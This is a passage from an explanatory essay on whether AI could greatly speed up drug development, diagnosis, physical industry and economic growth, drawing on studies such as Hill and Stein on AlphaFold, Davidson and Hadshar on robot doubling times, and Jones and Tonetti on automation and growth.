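Together, these stages take 13.5 years and cost about $260 million. But only 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval, and including the cost of the failures brings the total per approved drug to about $870 million. Higher estimates usually also include the returns investors give up while they wait. The odds of approval may be lower than those in the table, because the FDA puts the Phase 3 pass rate at only 25% to 30%.

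If AI made the first stage instant and changed nothing else, a successful drug would take 9 years instead of 13.5, so development would be 1.5 times as fast. If AI also chose better candidates, halving the failure rate in each trial phase and at review, a successful drug would still take 9 years because it would have to go through the same trials. But 42% of candidates would win approval instead of 12%, so the same number of candidates would yield about 3.6 times as many drugs.

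Fewer failures also save time when researchers must learn from one attempt before making the next. A laboratory might, for example, develop one drug candidate at a time until one wins approval. Each candidate would need 5.5 years of preparation and then spend an average of 3.5 years in trials and review, since most fail early. On average, the laboratory would need between eight and nine candidates, and about 77 years, to succeed.

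| Change | Years for a drug that succeeds first time | Average years when trying one candidate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 77 |
| Instant discovery | 9 | 38 |
| Half as many failures | 13.5 | 26 |
| Both | 9 | 15 |

The last column is an extreme case, because companies usually test many candidates at once. It also leaves out candidates that fail before human trials. But it shows why choosing better drugs could matter more than finding them faster.

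### AlphaFold and the search for new enzymes

The best evidence on what happens when AI removes a slow step comes from AlphaFold. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) summarises a study of the effects by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein. Only about 8% of the proteins in one of their main databases already had a shape determined by experiment. Hill and Stein compared research on those proteins with research on the rest, which had more to gain from the predictions.

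After the release, publications about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to publications about the others. By 2024 the difference was more than 35%. Laboratories did not cut back on their own measurements of protein shapes, and many used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting their data.

However, Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug experiments on the previously unsolved proteins. They suggest that biologists first have to establish which of these proteins matter in disease, so drugs may follow later. Their data end in 2024, too early to see most of the effects on medicine, but we would expect this result if finding a protein's shape was only one of several bottlenecks.

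Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports a more encouraging result. In an analysis of 5 million publications, patents and other records, papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who used it saw no such increase across their work as a whole. They may have used AlphaFold mainly in projects already closer to medicine, a problem Hill and Stein's comparison largely avoids. Google DeepMind supported the analysis, although Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report.

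AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes, whereas Amodei's virtual biologist would run whole projects. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a possible early example. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic had already said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations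 and that its biology team could not see them.

If people chose where to look, the discovery is evidence that AI can search very quickly, but only weak evidence that it can decide what is worth looking for. Either way, researchers still have to find out in the laboratory what the enzymes do.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The failure rate is especially important in the worked example, and there is still little data on how AI affects it. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) examined drugs from companies built around AI and found that 80% to 90% of them passed Phase 1. ProMarket puts the historical pass rate at about half.

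About 40% of the AI-discovered drugs tested in Phase 2 passed. ProMarket calls this ordinary, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an industry average of 29%. BioSpace reports that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the 40% means four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

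A strong Phase 1 record and a weaker Phase 2 record would make sense for AI-designed drugs. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on understanding the disease. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate in the table to 85% and the later rates stayed the same, 18% of candidates would win approval instead of 12%. That gain would be useful, but much smaller than the gain from halving every failure rate.

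Better data should arrive soon. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. By mid-November, three candidates had reached at least Phase 3, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Progress |
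|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | Under FDA review |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 began in September 2026, with results expected in 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two Phase 3 trials, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

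Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI's abilities, because AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took a placebo or one of several doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20 on placebo. This is promising for a disease that usually gets steadily worse, but each group was small and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. The Phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients for a year.

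Zasocitinib has much stronger results but a weaker claim to be an AI discovery. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also beat an approved rival in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). But its target was already known, and its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The research head at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

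Nimbus identified the compound for Takeda's psoriasis drug in 2020, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Even a drug that works very well will therefore have taken about seven years to get from discovery to an FDA decision. Other drugs fail despite AI's help. Bilodeau gives the example of an AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that did not get past an early trial.

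### Can AI diagnose patients better than doctors?

Better diagnosis could help patients even without new drugs. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" debate a case. The system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. Another AI model holds the case file and reveals each finding only on request.

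Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI system was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

This is strong evidence that AI can reason through a case one step at a time, which is harder than answering an exam question that contains all the facts. The comparison with doctors is less fair than it looks because, as TechCrunch pointed out, hospitals would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. Journals also choose cases with an interesting, confirmed answer, so a test made up of them cannot measure how often the system would alarm healthy people or order unnecessary tests.

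Real patients may also forget symptoms, describe them badly or refuse a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. In a separate test of emergency-room diagnosis, an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right 67% of the time, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This gap is smaller than the one in the simulation, which is a reason for caution, although the two studies used different systems and cases.

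### Could trials become much faster?

Amodei's forecast requires trials to speed up as well as discovery. He envisions about a year per drug from start to finish, with a few attempts at each problem. At that pace, researchers could learn from several generations of drugs within a decade. If human trials and review still took eight years, researchers would complete only one generation, and most of the drugs AI discovered during the decade would still be in trials when it ended.

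The most basic obstacle is that cells, animals and computer models predict human biology poorly. Every drug in Phase 2 looked promising in the laboratory, yet about two-thirds of them fail. Amodei hopes AI will develop better laboratory models or simulations, which would reduce the number of attempts needed. This could be AI's most valuable contribution to medicine, but developers would have to check the new models against results in people, and those results arrive slowly.

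Amodei's best argument about trials is that many are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to distinguish its effect from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. The first Covid-19 vaccines show how fast a trial can be when the effect is large. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had more than 40,000 volunteers, and 170 infections were enough for a clear answer because 162 of them were in the placebo group. Amodei says regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and thinks two months might have been enough.

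But those vaccines had unusual advantages. Scientists had studied related viruses and mRNA for years, governments paid for doses in advance, and the virus was spreading so widely that trial volunteers caught it within months. A drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease could be just as effective and still need a trial lasting many years, because healthy volunteers take that long to become ill.

Amodei also blames regulation for unnecessary delay. Abolishing the final review would save only about a year and a half of the 13.5 years in the table, and the FDA's review of zasocitinib should take roughly six months under a faster procedure. Regulators affect the timeline more through the size and length of the trials they require. Shorter trials would get good drugs to patients sooner, but would also let through more drugs that are useless or harmful.

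Adaptive trials could save time without lowering the standard of evidence as much. Researchers agree in advance on rules for changing the trial as results come in, such as dropping a dose that isn't working or adding a new drug. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments this way and found within about three months that a cheap steroid saved lives. It was quick partly because it measured deaths within 28 days. Adaptive designs help less when each patient's outcome takes years to appear.

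For slow diseases, researchers can use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Cancer trials often measure how long a tumour takes to grow, which gives an answer sooner than measuring how long patients live. But a drug that slows a tumour may not extend life. In November 2026, a large trial found that a new lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, delayed the disease's progression compared with a standard treatment when each was given with chemotherapy. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the drug helped patients live longer.

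A surrogate can also be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

Ageing is the hardest case, because directly testing whether a drug extends life could take decades. Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, such as a blood test, that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing. AI might quickly find good candidate biomarkers in old blood samples and medical records. But this data can only show that people with better readings tend to live longer. Researchers would have to give at least the first drugs that improve the reading to people and wait to find out whether they also extend life.

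## How far could AI speed up energy, construction and manufacturing?

An engineer can often find out within weeks whether a new machine works, while a drug developer may have to wait years. Physical industry might therefore be easier to speed up than medicine. But every extra factory, power station or robot needs materials, land and labour, which intelligence alone can't supply. In Kording and Marinescu's model, the size of the physical sector limits what additional intelligence can achieve, so AI's effect depends heavily on whether it can make that sector grow.

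### Robots that build robots

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call the accelerating industrial growth they predict an "industrial explosion". Machines have taken over a lot of factory work without causing one, because people still had to operate and repair them, and a company that kept buying machines would eventually run out of workers. If AI-controlled robots could do almost all skilled physical work, they could mine materials, make parts and build more factories and robots, so the supply of workers would grow with the supply of machines.

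In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to begin before robots are good enough. AI would first direct human workers, much as in the sensor-filled refinery that Smith imagined. They estimate that the best manual workers produce about twice as much as average ones, and the best-run firms about three times as much as average firms. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Multiplying these gives a roughly tenfold gain.

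That estimate is probably too high. Top firms often have better equipment, which AI could not quickly give to everyone else, and twice as many workers would need more tools and more places to work. But a twofold gain would still be very large and would not require progress in robotics.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to take longer to automate, partly because there are far fewer records of how people do it. Their final stage, in which molecule-sized machines do the building, is much more speculative.

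### How fast could the robots multiply?

Both pairs of researchers estimate how long the stock of factories or robots would take to double once people were no longer needed.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories, MacAskill and Moorhouse | A factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of factories do so | About 2.5 years |
| Robots, MacAskill and Moorhouse | A $100,000 robot does $250,000 of work a year and costs $25,000 a year to run | Under 6 months |
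| Factories, Davidson and Hadshar | US manufacturers add $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment | About 2 years, or 1 year or less with AI management |
| Robots, Davidson and Hadshar | A $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year | 5 months, or about a year after allowing for new factories |

The estimates for robots are how long a robot would take to pay for itself at today's wages. If there were hundreds of millions of robots, the price of manual work would fall and each robot would earn much less. Money also can't buy more robots than factories have the capacity to make. The estimate from US manufacturing avoids these problems, but it leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply the factories and would eventually have to expand too. A first doubling time of a few years, which Davidson and Hadshar also suggest, seems easier to defend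 than one of a few months.

They expect later doublings to be faster, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Using data from other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would take just under six years.

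By then each doubling would take only hours. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, and point out that fruit flies, which have brains and can move around, can double their numbers in days. But a robot factory has to start with ore, while fruit flies feed on ready-made sugar and protein.

The weakest step is assuming that lower costs mean faster construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, which shows that costs can keep falling through many doublings. But it doesn't show that a solar-panel factory can build another one 200 times faster. Davidson and Hadshar warn that one kind of equipment that improved slowly could hold back the rest.

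### Sunlight, land and copper

Physical growth has to stop eventually. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers whether it would stop before the world economy reached "explosive growth", defined as at least 30% a year, or about ten times today's rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, while MacAskill and Moorhouse put it at 10,000 times. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and people use about 20 terawatts, so the higher estimate is closer by that measure. Only around half of that sunlight reaches the ground. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that energy and land leave room for the economy to grow roughly a hundredfold without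 any improvement in efficiency. At 30% a year, that would take between 17 and 18 years.

So these limits would not prevent a period of explosive growth, though they might end it within a generation. The supply of equipment could be a tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice China's best rate. They think AI could help achieve this and that shortages of land, energy or equipment are unlikely to rule it out.

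Materials are another possible obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising energy use a hundredfold with current solar designs would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the 6.6 billion tonnes in known and estimated deposits. They argue that better technology could extract copper from poorer rock or replace copper with other materials. That is plausible, since past shortages have usually led to substitutes. But opening a mine often takes more than a decade, which is a problem for an economy doubling every year or two.

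### Where robots stand in 2026

Current robot production is far from any of this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast annual production had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
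| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots started from only a few hundred machines, and buyers have mostly wanted them for research or marketing because most cannot yet do much useful work. On building sites, robots drive piles for some solar farms and mark out some floor plans, but people still do most of the surrounding work.

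Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. The Second World War gives some idea of how quickly factories can respond. Annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the war. Even with government money and wartime urgency, though, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

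A robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. Manufacturers would also run short of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

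Ten million robots, each working five times as many hours as a person, would do the work of 50 million people. That is about 1.5% of the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, so even after a very successful start, robots would take years to change the whole economy. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots helping to build robots, so their analysis describes the early years of an industrial explosion better than the later ones.

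### Fifty years of worse building

Better technology has not always made building more efficient. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) finds that output per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. In manufacturing, which also assembles physical objects, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Construction firms' capital grew slightly faster than capital in the economy as a whole, so they were not short of equipment.

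Part of the decline may be measurement error, because statisticians have to judge how much of a rise in building prices reflects better buildings. The decline disappears when Goolsbee and Syverson adjust for inflation with the price index for the whole economy instead of the one for construction. They also measured housing construction in physical terms, which avoids this problem, and found that productivity was flat at best, still well behind the rest of the economy. The problem extends beyond the United States. Across 29 mostly rich countries, construction productivity grew by 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for their economies overall.

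The work of building homes does not seem to be the obstacle to higher productivity. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of homes built per worker rose rapidly between 1940 and 1970, then plummeted, and attributed much of the problem to local land-use rules. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the research, explains that strict rules favour small projects and therefore small firms, which invest less in technology. Builders with more than 500 employees produce over four times as many homes per worker as the smallest firms. Large firms may also be more productive for other reasons, so making every builder larger would not bring a fourfold gain.

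AI might help small builders more than earlier technology did, because a firm with five employees can rent planning software but cannot afford a factory for prefabricated walls. Even with AI, they would still need permission to build 500 identical houses.

### Why roads became more expensive

US motorways are a good test because their design stayed fairly similar for decades. *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021) examines federal and state spending on the Interstate highway system. The government planned to build the system in 13 years, but it took more than 40. According to *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, a new mile cost about $8.75 million until 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, adjusted for inflation.

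Wages and the prices of materials barely rose, and Brooks and Liscow found little sign that states had left the most difficult routes until last. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase in costs, and lawsuits over land use for about a quarter, though these explanations may overlap. Around 1970, new laws and court decisions gave citizens more power to challenge government plans. Brooks and Liscow found no significant link between a state's income and its costs before then. Broadstreet's *Infrastructure Revolts* adds that roads became more winding from the 1970s, when citizens' objections began to have more influence.

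The evidence is only suggestive, because many other things changed at the same time. But if this explanation is right, some of the extra money went towards things people wanted, such as a road that avoided their neighbourhood. Richer people may be more willing to pay for such changes and better at demanding them. AI that made everyone richer could therefore increase opposition to building, even as it made the engineering easier.

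MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow permits would become extremely expensive, and that any country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. The speed at which China builds factories gives this some support. But many democracies still build slowly even though they could already gain a lot by building faster, because the people who would live near a project can vote or sue, while most of the benefits go to people elsewhere.

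### A power line from plan to completion

SunZia is a 550-mile power line designed to bring wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers began planning in about 2006 and applied for federal permission in 2008. They got final approval about fifteen years later, in 2023, after objections from the military and conservation groups and a change of route. Construction began that September and was due to take less than three years.

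| Change | Design | Approval | Construction | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| Instant design | 0 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Instant design and construction twice as fast | 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Approval in three years, with no other change | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| All of these | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Faster approval would save twelve years, compared with three and a half for instant design and much faster construction combined. SunZia is an extreme case, and projects that need less approval would gain more from better engineering.

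AI could shorten parts of the approval stage. It could compare thousands of routes to find one with fewer conflicts, draft environmental studies, and help officials read public comments. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, began working with Microsoft on AI that drafts the engineering and safety reports needed for nuclear permits. But a survey of migrating birds still has to wait for the migration, and much of SunZia's delay came from people disagreeing about where the line should go. Opponents can use AI too, and if it makes detailed legal challenges easier to write, approval could take even longer.

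### What urgent demand can hurry

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers used for AI, show how quickly companies can build when they are willing to pay heavily for speed. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built one called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it had 100,000 AI chips running there within 122 days.

xAI saved time by putting its data centre in an empty factory. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution and argued that the turbines needed permits. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, long after the data centre had opened.

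Colossus is good evidence that money and urgency can greatly shorten construction and installation, even in a country where large projects are usually slow. But xAI was fast partly because it used a building, chips and turbines that other companies had already made. The number of empty factories near a power supply is limited, and by 2025 the makers of large gas turbines were booked years ahead. If hundreds of companies tried this at once, they would have to wait for new turbine factories and power lines.

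## Would automated research make the whole economy grow much faster?

A discovery raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research, which leads to more discoveries. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, rather than faster and faster as one might expect from a loop that has been running for centuries.

The usual explanation is that research has depended on people, and money can't produce more of them on demand. Kremer's loop, in which better technology led to more people and so to more ideas, broke when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, countries have expanded research mainly by educating more people for it and moving them out of other work. The US has done this on a large scale, but its population limits how many researchers it can have. Because each improvement takes more research than the last, the extra researchers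 have only kept growth steady.

If AI could do all of a researcher's work, money could again increase the number of researchers, by buying the chips and electricity to run them. Their research would raise income, which could pay for more research. Growth would speed up if each round of this loop produced more than the one before.

### When does growth feed on itself?

Erdil and Besiroglu answer this with a standard growth model. Let K stand for everything that people can build, such as machines and offices. Output is

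Y = A × K^β,

where A is technology and β (beta) is the percentage by which output rises when K grows by 1%. With human workers, β is about a third, because new machines are of limited use without more people to run them. If AI could do every job, K would include the workers. An economy could then build a second copy of every factory along with its staff, so β would be close to 1.

Spending more on research also improves technology. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate, based on Bloom and colleagues' data, that 1% more research eventually raises A by about 0.32%. Growth accelerates if this number and β add up to more than 1. The table shows what happens when an economy doubles both K and its research.

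| | Human workers (β = 1/3) | AI workers (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplied by, from doubling K | 1.26 | 2 |
| Output multiplied by, from better technology | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both together | 1.57 | 2.5 |

With human workers, doubling investment raises output only 1.57-fold, so the next doubling is harder to afford. With AI workers, it raises output 2.5-fold, so the next doubling takes roughly a fifth less time. If the first doubling took ten years and technology kept pace, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 years.

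Economists call it a singularity when output in a growth model becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy can have infinite output, so the result only means that growth would keep accelerating until something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of land, slowed it down.

The result holds as long as β is above 0.68, so AI workers and machines don't have to be perfect replacements for everything else, and there is some room for inputs that nobody can build. But it assumes that more workers and more research drove past growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to the rival view that institutions, such as secure property rights, matter more, in which case a larger workforce would achieve less.

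### Growth without better technology

Increasing returns are the first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers of explosive growth. Another is that AI workers could multiply quickly even if technology stood still, because their output would pay for more of them. They calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if the cost of building one AI worker were below

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

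where s is the share of output that goes into investment. To estimate the cost, they used a best guess that the human brain does about a thousand trillion calculations per second. Hardware that fast cost around $15,000 when they wrote in 2023. At that price, an economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumed $15,000 cost of matching a worker. If matching a worker took ten times as much computing, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, but many jobs also need a robot body, which $15,000 would not have bought.

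Their remaining driver of faster growth is a burst of automation. Suppose replacing people with AI would eventually make output ten times as large, after which growth would return to normal. That change would add less than 5% a year if spread over 50 years, but 29% a year if spread over nine. A temporary surge could therefore look much like a permanent acceleration to anyone living through it.

### Could rules or preferences stop it?

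Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth and think that none of them rules it out. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Erdil and Besiroglu take especially seriously the possibility that governments could restrict the training or use of AI. But they think such restrictions would generally have to be global and long-lasting to prevent much faster growth, because a country that allowed AI would gain a great deal and training a given model keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reply to the idea that governments will ban advanced AI, but a weaker one to concerns about ordinary rules on land, medicine and professional licences, which already slow growth in many countries without any global agreement. For the world economy to grow by 30% a year, most large economies would have to relax such rules.

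Another objection is that people may prefer goods and services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu find this less convincing, since AI that could flexibly replace workers would be good at supplying whatever customers wanted. That seems right for cars or tax returns, but the human being is part of what people want from live sport or a friend's company in old age. These are a small share of spending today, but the share could rise as everything else became cheap.

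Another objection to the argument is the long record of steady growth. Tom Davidson's earlier report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, lists among the obvious doubts that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record and that no part of the economy has shown it. Davidson replies that without a deeper understanding of what drives growth, 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase in the growth rate. This is a fair reason to keep the possibility open, though it gives no reason to expect 30%.

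### Two loops that reinforce each other

Erdil and Besiroglu's model treats research as a single activity, but progress in one sector can make research in others more productive. Better software could make automated researchers more capable, better chips would let more of them run, and progress in manufacturing would make the chips cheaper. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe these connections as an innovation network.

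Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive, which improves technology further. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the economy has only one sector, AI does all the research, and 1% more research improves technology by 0.8%.

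- With only the technological loop, a 1% improvement makes the AI researchers 1% more productive. That leads to a further improvement of 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on. The loop fades after a total gain of 5%.
- Now suppose the first improvement also raises output by enough to buy 0.5% more research. The next improvement is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2%, the one after that is 1.44%, and growth keeps accelerating.
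- If AI does only half of the research, the next improvement is 0.6% even with both loops, and the process fades again.

Good's intelligence explosion corresponds to the technological loop within AI research. On its own, that loop can sustain an explosion only if 1% more research improves AI by at least 1%. The economic loop lowers that requirement, so AI could set off explosive growth even if the technological loop were too weak to sustain an intelligence explosion by itself.

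Davidson and colleagues also ran what they call a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity within six years.

The 5% is a modest assumption, but full automation of software research is a strong one. AI already does much of the engineering, but it did badly at inventing a new training method in Epoch AI's test. The simulation would not apply if people still had to choose which methods to try, or if software research turned out to need far more computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether it needs that much.

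Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Benjamin Jones's formula for research helps explain why. In his main example, halving the share of tasks left to people raises the ceiling on research speed fourfold. The ceiling can rise ahead of actual progress and never limit it if AI keeps taking over tasks quickly, but it stops rising if automation stalls at 95% of tasks. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that are hardest to automate.

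### What if some tasks became infinitely productive?

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also model a feedback loop between ideas, output and research, but they expect it to accelerate much more slowly. Their approach builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that automating research could cause a singularity, but that essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold growth back.

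Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, begin with an extreme example. Suppose tasks that make up a share s of GDP become infinitely productive overnight, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so 1/(1 − s) is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. With σ at 0.3, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Raising 1.02 to that power gives about 1.009, so unlimited free software would increase output by less than 1%.

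The potential gain from cognitive work is larger. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely with a computer. So s is one-third, and 1/(1 − s) is 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power of 0.43 gives 1.19, so infinitely productive cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger. The table shows how much this result depends on σ.

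| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | About 3,700% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The 19% figure assumes that the amount of other work stays fixed, although people who lost office jobs could move into it. If they all took the remaining human jobs, such as building and nursing, and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing those jobs and the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%. Many accountants would not be good electricians at first, so the true figure would probably be between these two.

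The calculation also covers only the direct effect on output. Infinitely productive cognitive work would include a lot of research, and the machines it improved would keep raising output for decades. Jones and Tonetti account for this later effect in the main part of their model.

### Automation since 1950

To choose realistic numbers for that model, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how automation had affected past growth. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each had been automated over time. For private business as a whole, they put the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

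They argue that replacing a person with a machine brings almost no gain at first. A bakery buys a kneading machine when it becomes slightly cheaper than paying someone to knead, so the initial saving is tiny. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. By their estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

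Automation could have spread so far without speeding up growth because people kept moving to the remaining tasks, which improved slowly and took up a large share of spending. This explanation is appealing, but the numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### A slow projection and a fast one

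In the full model, businesses and laboratories use some of the economy's output to produce new ideas. These ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, so firms use machines for more tasks, output rises, and research gets more money. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two rates of improvement.

In the slow version, machines keep improving as they have in private business generally. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant 2% growth. The projections Charles Jones presented in May are very similar.

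The fast version assumes that every machine improves as quickly as computers have. In the March projections, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In the May projections, growth in 2040 is 13%. But these dates are probably too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, about twice the normal US rate.

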